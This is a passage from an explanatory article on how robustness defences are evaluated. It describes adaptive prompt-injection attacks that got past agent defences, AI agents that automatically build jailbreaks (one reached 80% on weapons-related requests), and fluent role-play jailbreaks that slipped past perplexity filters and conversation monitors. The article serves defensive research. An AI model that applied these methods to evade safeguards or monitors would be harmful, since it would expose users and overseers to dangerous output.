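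Two of the results show why an attack's ability to adapt matters. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked. When the researchers supplied those details, the search soon found injections that took effect in the real run but not in the dummy one, and its success rate rose to 95%. (Security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows how a system is designed.) Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker did badly at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly improved on them. An evaluator with a smaller budget might have stopped earlier and declared the defence sound.

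Nasr and colleagues did not show that every defence fails. They left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. An injected instruction can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack was certain to fail in most of the test cases. Such systems can handle only some kinds of task, however, and the researchers say a fair test would need cases in which the agent's actions depend on what it reads.

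The figures are also not a ranking of the twelve defences. Nasr and colleagues used different tests and attacks for different defences because, they write, there is "no unified evaluation procedure across these defenses".

### Tests on AI agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result for agents a few months earlier. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they tested eight defences against prompt injection and got past all of them, and their attacks consistently succeeded more than 50% of the time.

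*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) presents a benchmark meant to make this kind of testing repeatable. Language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacking model uses the defending model's response to change its approach in the next round, while the defending model has no memory of earlier rounds. The attacks succeed 0–1% of the time if only the first round counts, and 8.3–19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

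Some of this increase might come from making more attempts rather than from adapting. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 14% of the time. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would also have to run 15 attempts chosen in advance. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about tests that allow only one attempt.

Jain and colleagues also found that three attacking models together produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Attacks succeeded at similar rates overall against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT-5.4. The rankings of the defending models agreed poorly across scenarios, scoring 0.21 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). A benchmark with a few scenarios changed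 could therefore have ranked the models differently.

### Why adaptive tests are hard to standardise

The RobustBench website describes adaptive evaluations as very useful but time-consuming, and says they "cannot be standardized by definition". If an expert's attack fails, the reader can't easily tell whether the defence was strong or the expert missed something.

Researchers also have little incentive to design an attack against a single defence. Carlini and colleagues observe that academics don't usually regard breaking one defence as a research contribution, so papers about attacks tend to break eight, ten or thirteen at once. A defence that nobody selects for such a paper may never be tested with an attack designed for it.

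An evaluator can't attack a defence that won't run, and getting someone else's defence to run can be difficult. Carlini and colleagues identified 211 sufficiently different papers on evasion defences with public code. They spent a few hours on each and got 46 working. The usual obstacles were outdated software libraries and missing instructions, which don't show whether the original results were right.

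Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. In the classic image problem, an attack succeeds if the model gives the wrong label, and the attacker may change each pixel only up to a set amount. With a language model, a "harmful" answer has no formal definition, and the prompt has no natural limit, since a chatbot shouldn't give dangerous instructions however the user asks. Researchers must also decide which successes to count. If a user supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but reveals no important weakness.

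In some threat models, the attacker can also retrain the model. An evaluator then has to search through changes to the model's parameters as well as its inputs, and the parameters often have about a thousand times as many dimensions.

Searching for attacks is also harder with text than with images, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly and measure the effect but can't change a word by a small amount. Gradients are therefore less useful for text, and when Rando and colleagues wrote, human experts still found stronger attacks than programs did. Developers of defences can't prove that a model resists every permitted attack if nobody has defined which attacks are permitted.

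Evaluation has no simple measure of success, so many researchers use another language model as the judge. The evaluator also has to check that a defended model is still useful, because a chatbot could be perfectly safe by refusing everything. Companies often update their models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to test the same system.

This argument is more convincing for jailbreaks than for attacks on agents. A program can check whether an agent sent an email it shouldn't have, and AgentDojo works this way. But the automatic check sometimes failed in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, and human judges had to settle the disputed cases.

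The argument as a whole faces objections, some of which appear in an earlier workshop version, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. One is that the problems are harder because researchers have finally moved from artificial exercises to real security. Another is that preventing one kind of behaviour in all circumstances may be simpler than labelling every possible picture correctly. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real danger is worthwhile even if nobody can measure it precisely, but for scientific progress they recommend narrower, formally defined problems.

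RobustBench partly supports that advice. It could standardise its test because it had a clear measure of success, a fixed limit on the attacker and a restricted class of defences. The test made progress measurable, but after years of work on this narrow problem, the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of small images under attack.

### Automating the attacker

If AI systems could design adaptive attacks, an evaluator could standardise the attacker instead of the attack. The evaluator would give the same AI system the same instructions and budget for every defence, and the system would design a different attack for each one.

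Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well AI agents design attacks against specific defences. An agent receives the code of an image defence, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it may change them, and must return altered pictures that fool the model. The attack succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 that other researchers had rewritten as clear teaching exercises.

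In the first version, from March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching exercises but only 13% of the original defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the original defences, breaking 21%. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. The version published at ICML later that year, *AutoAdvExBench*, reports 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for the best combination of agents, which also broke 87% of the exercises.

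Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 original defences running in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow. AI agents have become much better programmers, so the 2025 rates probably understate what current agents could do. A more serious failure was that the agent never found the right way around obfuscated gradients, a step for which evaluators have needed human experts.

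AI systems made more progress on attack design in 2026. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents a library of existing attack programs, the results of each, and a way to test new ones within a fixed computing budget. The agents worked without human help, and later attempts could build on each new program. The resulting programs beat more than 30 existing methods. Against one open safety model from OpenAI, they succeeded on up to 80% of test requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while the existing programs reached at most 50%. The agents had full access to the model's internals.

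*Claudini* reports that these programs rarely contained new ideas, but an evaluator may not need them. Nasr and colleagues also noticed no entirely new strategies in their evolutionary search, which still broke most of the defences. Combining known methods and adjusting them to the target may be enough to test a defence much more rigorously than most developers now do.

*AutoRISE* (2026) lets an agent rewrite the whole attack program. This worked better than letting it choose from a library of strategies, and choosing from a library worked better than adjusting only the settings. The attacks carried over to five families of language models. If what the agent may change matters this much, a standard test has to specify it, along with how much computing the agent may use.

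An attacker can also achieve a high success rate with many versions of one attack. *AutoPI* (November 2026), a system for testing agents against prompt injection, tries to find substantially different attacks instead. Finding one weakness shows that a defence can fail, but developers who repair only that weakness may leave others untouched.

Automation therefore answers much of the objection about expert labour, but the result still depends on how good the attacker is. People and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 cases, and in nine of them only people found an attack. A newer AI system may find an attack that an older one missed, so a defence's score can get worse even if the defence hasn't changed. Developers might also tune their defences to resist the standard attacker, and Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks as a target in this way.

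Repeating the test exactly can also be difficult. *AutoRISE* relied on commercial models to judge its attacks, and these models may behave differently after the companies update them. To compare a new defence with an old one, an evaluator may have to keep the old attacker and judge available, or retest the old defence with the new attacker and judge.

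## Turning a table of attacks and defences into a verdict

Testing several attacks against several defences produces a table with a row for each defence, a column for each attack and a success rate in each cell. To recommend a defence, the evaluator must combine the figures in each row, and different ways of combining them can favour different defences. Researchers argued over this in 2019, after one team published an unusually large table and averaged across it.

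### DEEPSEC and its critique

DEEPSEC, which Ling, Ji and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019, is a software platform for testing image classifiers against evasion. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021), it has 16 attacks, 13 defences, ten measures for attacks and five for defences. The five defence measures compare a model's behaviour on ordinary images with and without the defence. They cover the change in accuracy, the share of images the model newly gets right, the share it newly gets wrong, and shifts in its confidence and its output probabilities. These measures describe a defence's side effects. To measure protection, Ling and colleagues tested the defended models on images that the attacks had altered.

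They concluded that most defences could stop some attacks but none could stop them all, and that defences which retrain the model usually did better than the others. They also found that programs for detecting altered images worked about equally well.

Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers who had described obfuscated gradients the year before, objected to DEEPSEC on the project's GitHub page and then in a short paper. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) argued that DEEPSEC's main results were misleading. Carlini also presented it as a poster at the conference that had published DEEPSEC.

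The central objection was that DEEPSEC averaged each defence's results over all attacks. An attacker will use whatever works best, so a defence is only as good as its result against the strongest attack. A simple form of adversarial training had the best average on CIFAR-10, but stronger attacks had already shown that it was less robust than the method of Mądry and colleagues, whichever way one measured the size of the change to an image.

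The average also mixed threat models. Some of DEEPSEC's attacks limit the largest change to any pixel value, others limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and a few limit how many pixels may change. Carlini explained that a robustness of 60% under this average would describe an attacker who picks the first kind of limit 50% of the time, the second 45% and the third 5%, then picks a random attack of that kind, and fails 60% of the time, and he objected that "no attacker would follow this protocol".

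Carlini also objected that Ling and colleagues had computed the altered images on an undefended model and then used the same images against the defended models. The GitHub discussion *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019) compares this to calling a new kind of computer secure because malware written for other machines fails on it.

Later results from Guo and colleagues show how misleading replayed attacks can be. They tested networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a standard gradient attack. An undefended network kept 70.6% accuracy when they computed the altered images on a different network and 0% when they attacked it directly. An adversarially trained network kept 26.6% and 5.5% in the same two tests. The replayed attack therefore made the undefended network look far more robust than the defended one. DEEPSEC's attacks came from an undefended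 version of the same model, so its error may have been smaller.

Some of the problems were in the software. DEEPSEC reported that a one-step gradient attack on MNIST succeeded 30.4% of the time. When Carlini reimplemented the attack and ran it on the same model, it succeeded 66% of the time. The platform's version of the defence by Mądry and colleagues used a small network and 20 passes through the training data, but the original method calls for a large network and 83 passes. Carlini examined four attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each.

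Ling and colleagues also gave no error bars. Carlini ran their one-step attack 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. With that much variation, a ten-point gap between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

Even correct cells in the table may not be comparable, because the success rates may come from different sets of images. DEEPSEC tested defences only on images that had already fooled the undefended model, which left 134 images for the attack LLC and 1,000 for ILLC, a repeated-step version of it. Against one defence, LLC succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on 163, but LLC had the higher success rate, at 39% compared with 16.3%.

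### The authors' reply

The owner of DEEPSEC's code repository, writing for the authors, had answered both main objections on GitHub before the critique appeared. In the discussion *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019), the owner accepted that security is a worst-case guarantee but argued that practical security is often relative. People consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, for example, although neither can withstand every attack. The authors wanted to capture such differences. They added that the method of Mądry and colleagues is more robust only against changes within the limit it was trained for.

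Carlini agreed that no system is perfectly secure but said that worst-case accuracy already allows comparisons between imperfect defences. For example, at the usual limit on how much an attack may change a CIFAR-10 image, Mądry and colleagues' model keeps about 45% accuracy and PixelDefend keeps 9%.

The Windows comparison is a good argument for some averages. Most home users face mass-produced malware that isn't aimed at them in particular, so the average damage over the malware in circulation is a sensible measure of their risk. But that average has to weight each attack by how often it occurs, whereas DEEPSEC's weights depended on how many attacks of each kind the researchers had put in the platform.

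On replayed attacks, the authors replied that their paper says near the start that the attacker knows the model but is unaware of the defence. They also argued that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. That is true, but a stronger attack still gives a more accurate upper limit on robustness than a replayed one. Carlini asked them to repeat the restriction on the attacker's knowledge with every conclusion, because a speaker at another conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against attackers with full access.

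Part of this dispute was over vocabulary. Ling and colleagues called their attacker "white-box" because it knew the undefended model, while Carlini used the term for an attacker with direct access to the defended model. Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) avoid the ambiguity in *CARE*, a later platform for security software, by using a separate term, "transparent-box", for an attacker who knows both the model and its defences.

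The critique influenced later work, including *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020). That paper lists the replayed attacks, the faulty implementations and the averaging among DEEPSEC's flaws, and says it tried to avoid them. It reports robustness as curves.

### The mean, the worst attack and the worst attack on each input

Reporting the result of the strongest attack instead of the average can still greatly overstate a model's robustness. Suppose a model classifies ten inputs correctly when nobody attacks it. Attack A breaks inputs 1, 2 and 3, attack B breaks 4, 5 and 6, and attack C breaks 2, 7 and 8. Each attack leaves seven inputs correct, so the mean robust accuracy and the robust accuracy under the strongest attack are both 70%.

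An attacker who can choose a different attack for each input does much better. Together the three attacks break inputs 1 to 8, leaving only 9 and 10, so robust accuracy is 20%.

To write the three calculations down, let $c_{ia}$ be 1 if the model classifies input $i$ correctly under attack $a$ and 0 if it doesn't, with $n$ inputs and $m$ attacks:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} c_{ia}, \qquad \text{worst attack} = \min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} c_{ia}, \qquad \text{per input} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{a} c_{ia}.$$

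The per-input figure is never higher than the figure for the worst attack, which is never higher than the mean. AutoAttack, and therefore RobustBench, uses the per-input rule.

Each calculation fits a different attacker. The per-input figure fits a malware author who has a copy of the detector and can try three disguises on each file before releasing it. The worst-attack figure fits someone who must choose one disguise for all their files and gets no feedback. The mean fits attackers who choose without regard to the defence, if the weights match how often they use each attack.

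The mean is also easy to distort, even by accident. If the evaluator adds an attack D that never works, the mean rises from 70% to 77.5% although the model is no safer. The other two figures stay at 70% and 20%, because a new attack can lower them but never raise them.

Readers can't calculate the per-input figure, the share of inputs that withstand every attack, from a published table of success rates. Three attacks that each break three inputs out of ten could all break the same three, leaving 70% unbroken, or nine different ones, leaving 10%. Readers can tell which only if the evaluator publishes each attack's result on every input.

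### Twenty-three metrics without a total

Guo and colleagues criticised earlier evaluations for a different reason, arguing that accuracy under attack reveals too little about a defence's weaknesses. They put together 23 metrics, several of them from DEEPSEC.

Six of the metrics describe the test images. Three measure how visible the changes are, and three measure how much of the network the test exercises. For one of the latter, the evaluator records the range of outputs that each artificial neuron produces on the training data, divides it into 100 equal sections, and calculates the share of sections that the test images reach.

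The other 17 describe the model. They include its accuracy with and without attacks, its confidence in its wrong answers, its errors on images spoiled by things like snow or blur, and its distance from the decision boundary, where the label changes.

Guo and colleagues advise choosing metrics to suit the purpose, for example using the boundary distance to study random noise, and they don't combine the metrics into a total. This avoids arbitrary weights but leaves the verdict to the reader, and the metrics often give conflicting results.

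One version of the boundary distance moves each image in random directions until the label changes. On ImageNet, a defence called ALP scored highest on this version with 45.2, the undefended network came second with 35.2, and standard adversarial training scored 18.1. A second version counts the steps an attack needs. On that version, ALP scored 3.0 and the undefended network 2.2, far below the 19.9 of another defence, TRADES. All these models had accuracy between 0% and 0.2% under AutoAttack. Someone who looked only at the first version could have chosen a network with no defence over one with adversarial training.

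The paper's summary describes TRADES as the most robust defence on small datasets against almost all attacks, which doesn't match the paper's figures. In the main CIFAR-10 results, a defence called AWP kept 50.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 37.7% for ALP and 35.5% for TRADES, and AWP was ahead in every test where the attacker had full access to the model. A summary score with a stated formula would at least have let readers check the ranking.

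### CANARY and the methods of school examinations

*CANARY* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines 26 metrics into an overall score using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Unlike a simple sum of marks, which treats easy and hard questions alike, item response theory estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each examinee together, from the same set of answers.

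In the simplest version, an examinee of ability $t$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-b)}}.$$

An examinee with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. In security testing, the models are the examinees and their ability is robustness. Sun and colleagues also use the method in reverse to score the attacks' effectiveness. The platform includes 30 attacks, half white-box and half black-box, and the main experiment tested 15 models against 20 attacks.

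The theory depends on three assumptions, which *CANARY* states. All the questions must measure a single underlying ability, results on different questions must be independent given the examinee's ability and the questions' difficulty, and a more able examinee must have a higher expected score on every question.

Evasion results fit the first and third assumptions badly. Guo and colleagues found that models trained against one kind of change were vulnerable to others, so model X can be better than model Y against one attack and worse against another. Independence is also doubtful because many attacks are variants of the same gradient search, so if one attack succeeds on an image, the next often will too.

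A more basic problem is that success against one attack can make up for failure against another. In the simplest version of the theory, two examinees who answer the same questions and get the same number right receive the same ability score, whichever questions they missed. A model that withstands 19 of 20 attacks would therefore score very well, even though an attacker would use the twentieth. Exams can be scored this way because pupils don't face an opponent who chooses the questions.

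Sun and colleagues worried that a fixed limit on changes would keep some attacks from performing at their best, so for many of the attacks they adjusted the limit until raising it further no longer made the model wrong much more often. This is a reasonable way to compare attacks, but it makes models harder to judge because each model's score then combines attacks under different limits, which is one of the faults Carlini had found in DEEPSEC.

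*CANARY* also gives much less information about defences than about models and attacks. The article lists ten built-in defences, but the project's website, *Canary Freamwork* [sic], describes its collection of defences and its defence metrics as "Planned".

Item response theory may be more useful for deciding which tests to run. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, treats robustness as a hidden trait in the same way and shows how to choose each new test based on earlier results, as some computerised examinations do. An evaluator could then skip many tests that almost every model passes or almost every model fails.

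### MultiRobustBench and its two rankings

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) used both an average and a worst case, so readers can see how much the choice matters. It tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of evasion at 20 strengths each, which made 180 attacks per model and 2,880 tests in all. The attacks included limited changes to pixel values, shifts in colour, small movements of pixels and elastic distortions of the image.

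Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compared each model with a specialist. For every attack $P$ they trained a small network against that attack alone and recorded its accuracy under it, $\text{acc}^*(P)$. A model $h$ with accuracy $\text{acc}(h,P)$ then receives two scores:

$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}\right], \qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_{P}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}.$$

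CR stands for "competitiveness ratio", and $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over the attacks. Suppose a model has 45% accuracy under one attack, where the specialist has 60%, and 2% under another, where the specialist has 50%. Its ratios are 75 and 4, so it scores 39.5 on average and 4 in the worst case.

The highest average score was 67.76 and the highest worst-case score was 3.30. The models ranked first, second and third in the worst case ranked fourth, fifth and sixth on average, and they had the lowest accuracy on ordinary images. Someone choosing a single model by average score would therefore pick a different one from someone choosing by worst-case score.

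A worst-case score of 3.30 means that for at least one attack, the model's accuracy was 3.3% of the specialist's, and so no higher than 3.3%. A program that always answered "cat" would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, whatever the attacker did. It would therefore beat every model on the list, which is a weakness of the worst-case score. The benchmark excludes such a program because its gradients are zero.

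When Dai and colleagues trained one kind of model for longer, its average score generally rose but its worst-case score fell. The model got worse against elastic distortions while improving against all the other attack types. A researcher following only the average would have kept training. Extra training data raised the average score and left the worst-case score about the same.

One attack out of 180 decides the minimum, so including a distortion too strong for any model gives every model a similar low score. Comparing each model with a specialist helps, since the specialist will also do badly on it. But the evaluator still has to decide which distortions the threat model allows, and at what strengths.

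Dai and colleagues introduced a third score, the stability constant, to penalise models whose accuracy changes sharply between attacks of similar difficulty. The score is the largest change in accuracy per unit of difficulty between an attack the model saw in training and others of nearly equal difficulty, so lower is better. The model with the best average scored 1,901, while one that came third in the worst case scored 1.75. But the first model had trained on 8.84% of the attacks and the second on 0.55%. The maximum over many comparisons will usually be higher than the maximum over a few, so the score favours models that trained on fewer attacks.

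Neither ranking describes an attacker who chooses an attack separately for each input. Dai and colleagues combine two closely related attacks this way, counting an image as correct only if both fail. Across the nine attack types, however, they use the accuracy under the single type that lowers it most, so accuracy against an attacker who can try all nine on each image could be lower.

### The table as a game

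Averages and minimums treat the defence as fixed. A defender who can switch between defences has a choice to make as well, and game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on an opponent's decisions, offers a way to analyse both choices together. Take two defences and two attacks with these success rates:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defence 1 | 0% | 80% |
| Defence 2 | 40% | 20% |

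The attacker wants a high number and the defender a low one. The mean of the four cells is 35%, which is the expected result if each side chooses by tossing a coin.

Suppose the defender commits to a defence first and the attacker can see which one. The attacker answers defence 1 with attack 2, which succeeds 80% of the time, and defence 2 with attack 1, which succeeds 40% of the time. The defender's best choice is therefore defence 2, and the value is 40%. This order of moves fits a model that anyone can download, or a spam filter that stays the same for months while spammers probe it. The min-max formula for adversarial training has the same order.

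If the attacker commits first, the defender answers attack 1 with defence 1, which holds the attack's success rate to 0%, and attack 2 with defence 2, which holds it to 20%. The attacker therefore uses attack 2, and the value is 20%. This order applies when a computer worm is already spreading and can't be changed, while security staff choose how to block it. DEEPSEC's replayed images were similar in that the attacks were finished before the defences were applied.

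The defender can also choose at random. Suppose they use defence 1 with probability $p$ each time and defence 2 otherwise. The two attacks then succeed with probability

$$\text{attack 1: } 0.4(1-p), \qquad \text{attack 2: } 0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

Raising $p$ makes attack 1 less successful and attack 2 more successful, so the attacker's best success rate is lowest when both attacks succeed equally often. Setting $0.4 - 0.4p = 0.2 + 0.6p$ gives $p = 0.2$, and both attacks then succeed 32% of the time. Using defence 1 at random one time in five cuts the attacker's best success rate from 40% to 32% without any new defence.

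The attacker can guarantee a success rate of at least 32%. If they use attack 1 with probability $q$ and attack 2 otherwise, they succeed with probability $0.8(1-q)$ against defence 1 and $0.4q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.2q$ against defence 2. These are equal at $q = 0.6$, where both are again 32%. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, for a finite table of this kind, the two calculations always give the same figure, called the value of the game.

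The 32% figure applies to a service that picks a defence at random for each request and hides the choice. The attacker may know the odds but not which defence is in use. If they can find out before attacking, they will succeed 80% of the time against defence 1 and 40% against defence 2. Their overall success rate is then 48%, which is worse for the defender than always using defence 2. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection, since two independent attempts with a 32% chance each give the attacker a 54% chance of at least one success.

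Defence 1 looks poor on its own, with a worst case of 80%, but it helps the mixture because it stops attack 1 completely. An evaluator who ranked the defences by worst case and discarded the lower-ranked one would lose the eight-point improvement.

Duplicate attacks also don't affect the game, though they can reverse a ranking by average success rate. In the original table, the average is 40% against defence 1 and 30% against defence 2. If the evaluator adds a second column identical to attack 1, the averages become 27% and 33%, and defence 1 appears better. The game's values of 40%, 20% and 32% don't change.

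For a larger table, let $s(a,d)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $d$, and $p_d$ the probability of using defence $d$. The defender finds the smallest $v$ for which

$$\sum_d p_d\, s(a,d) \le v \;\text{ for every attack } a, \qquad \sum_d p_d = 1, \qquad p_d \ge 0.$$

This is a linear programme, a standard kind of problem that an ordinary computer could solve almost instantly for a table the size of DEEPSEC's. Getting accurate numbers for the cells is harder.

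### From the game to real attacks

Dai and colleagues also describe robustness as a game, but they use it to distinguish developers who know every attack in advance from those who know only some or none. The rules specify which attacks can occur and which of them the developers know about. The developers train a model, and they win if its error is close enough to the lowest that any model of that type could achieve against the full set of attacks. For all 16 models in the benchmark, the developers knew only some of the attacks or none. But the developers in the game commit to one model, and Dai and colleagues don't calculate the odds with which a defender should switch between several.

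Zhang and colleagues come closer to calculating a mixture. Their platform tests 12 detectors of malware, spam and network intrusions with 15 attacks and eight defences. Three of the attacks combine others. One averages them, one takes the strongest, and an adaptive one adjusts the combination to the defence. The researchers found that existing ways of combining models or training against several attacks didn't guarantee robustness to an adaptive attacker.

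They then developed a defence that trains one detector against a weighted mixture of attacks and searches for the weights that make the detector most robust. In their experiments, it resisted several attacks at once, including the adaptive ones. This resembles the defender's side of a game, except that the mixing happens during training and the finished detector is fixed. The same team designed both the defence and the adaptive attack, so an outside attacker would be a stricter test.

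Any such calculation covers only the attacks in the table. Suppose researchers find a third attack that succeeds 70% of the time against both defences. The value of the game rises from 32% to 70%, and no mixture of the two defences can lower it. The value calculated from known attacks is therefore only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

The missing attack may be a combination of those already listed. In the ten-input example, attacks A, B and C each succeed 30% of the time, so a table with one column for each would give the game a value of 30%. An attacker who can try all three on each input succeeds 80% of the time. The evaluator has to add "try all three" as a fourth column to include this attacker.

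Errors in the cells also affect the verdict. If one defence scores well by chance, the calculation will give it more weight than it deserves. In the two-by-two example, the eight-point gain from mixing could be due to chance if the standard deviation were nearly seven points, like the one Carlini measured.

The payoffs may also depend on how much a defence disrupts legitimate use. Suppose defence 1 blocks legitimate requests, and this harms the defender as much as $c$ extra percentage points of successful attacks. Using defence 1 one time in five gives a loss of $32 + 0.2c$, compared with 40 for always using defence 2, so the mixture is still better as long as $c$ is below 40.

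Costs to the attacker can change the answer more drastically. Suppose attack 2 takes so much work that the attacker would use it only if it offered at least 50 percentage points more success than attack 1. The attacker is now indifferent when

$$40(1-p) = 20 + 60p - 50,$$

which gives $p = 0.7$. If the defender uses defence 1 slightly less than 70% of the time, the attacker prefers the cheap attack 1 and succeeds only about 12% of the time. With exactly the same table of success rates, the best share for defence 1 has gone from 20% to almost 70%.

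That policy is risky, however, because it relies on an estimate of the resources each attack requires. If attack 2 turns out to require few, for instance because someone has automated it, the attacker will switch to it and succeed about 62% of the time. If the defender had ignored resources when choosing a policy, the attacker's success rate would have been 32%.

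## Can an evaluation be exhaustive? Listing attacks and proving bounds

Every verdict so far depends on which attacks the evaluator included. To try to leave nothing out, an evaluator can run a longer list of attacks, or define a set of permitted changes and prove that none of them works. The proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they only use changes in that set.

### A list of 576 attacks

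Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) tried to compile such a list systematically in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*. They took eight well-known evasion attacks, all of which use slopes calculated inside the model, and split them into six interchangeable parts. Three parts set the direction in which an attack changes the input: the measure of how wrong the model is (four options), the rule for picking out the most influential features (three) and the way of measuring the size of the change (three). The other parts control how the attack searches: whether it starts from a random point (two), how it keeps values within the valid range (two) and how it chooses its steps (four). Every combination is an attack, which gives

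$$4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 4 = 576.$$

Eight of these were the originals and 568 were new.

Some of the new attacks were better than the old ones. On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues recorded how large a change each attack needed to push a model's accuracy below 1%. Measured by the number of pixels altered, the best new attack needed a change 41% smaller than the best existing attack did. The change was 50% smaller when measured by straight-line distance and 8% smaller when measured by the largest change to any pixel. The standard gradient attack that Mądry and colleagues had used ranked 49th of the 192 attacks in its group.

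The researchers also counted computing time against attackers, because an attack that takes days is little use to someone who has to act in real time. They defined the penalty for an altered input as the size of the change plus $\theta$ times the computing time, and tried values of $\theta$ from 0 to 2.

To compare the attacks, they plotted a curve of the model's accuracy against budget for each one, then took the lowest accuracy at each budget. They called the result the Pareto Ensemble Attack. Suppose attack A leaves 60% accuracy at a small budget and 50% at a large one, while attack B leaves 80% and 10%. The ensemble leaves 60% and 10%, which neither attack achieves alone. The area between an attack's curve and the ensemble's curve measures how far the attack falls short. None of the 576 attacks matched the ensemble at every budget.

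Sheatsley and colleagues describe the ensemble as an upper bound on attack performance. But their formula picks a single attack for each budget, so an attacker who chooses an attack separately for each input could do better.

They ran the attacks on seven datasets (phishing websites, two collections of network intrusions, malware, MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10) and on models with and without adversarial training. The rankings depended heavily on the context, and those from CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to any other dataset. For one way of measuring the change on MNIST, the ten best attacks against the ordinary model had a median rank of 445th against the adversarially trained one. If an evaluator had chosen those ten to test the defence, about half of them would have been in the bottom quarter of attacks against it.

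### Attacks outside the list

The list can contain only attacks that can be built from its parts. Sheatsley and colleagues used three of AutoAttack's four components and left out the one that needs no gradients. They also left out attackers who can only send queries, attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer, and the extra rules that keep altered malware working. The list also excludes attacks that rotate an image, because they can't be built by combining these parts.

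The researchers designed the scheme so that others could add parts, and a fifth measure of error would add 144 attacks. But many of the combinations are closely related, so the total partly reflects how finely they divided the earlier attacks. It doesn't measure what share of all possible attacks they covered.

Attacks that a defence's developers didn't plan for can do great damage, as *MultiRobustBench* showed for image classifiers. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found something similar for chatbots in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They tested 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources on six downloadable language models with six defences. Developers had built most of these defences to stop computer-generated attacks, which often add a strange-looking string to a request. The 100 prompts were fluent and, for example, presented the harmful request as role-play or spread it over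 several messages.

One defence blocks text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. It detected none of the attacks in 3,000 tests. Another monitors the whole conversation for accumulating signs of harm, and it missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks. The monitor's published design doesn't specify how to add up the evidence, so Pratap and colleagues supplied their own rule, and a different one might catch more. But they didn't adapt any prompts to the defences, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

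### Proof by adding noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) made certificates practical for large image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, labels the copies with an ordinary classifier, and returns the most common label.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change to the image whose straight-line size is less than

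$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$ and

$$R \approx 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.$$

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. On the more familiar scale of 0 to 255, a distance of 0.64 allows an attacker to change one value by 163, a hundred values by about 16 each, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 3 each. The certificate therefore doesn't cover an attacker who may change every value by 8, the usual limit on RobustBench.

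The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. With two labels, the worst possible classifier divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. After a change of size $d$, that classifier still gives the original label with probability

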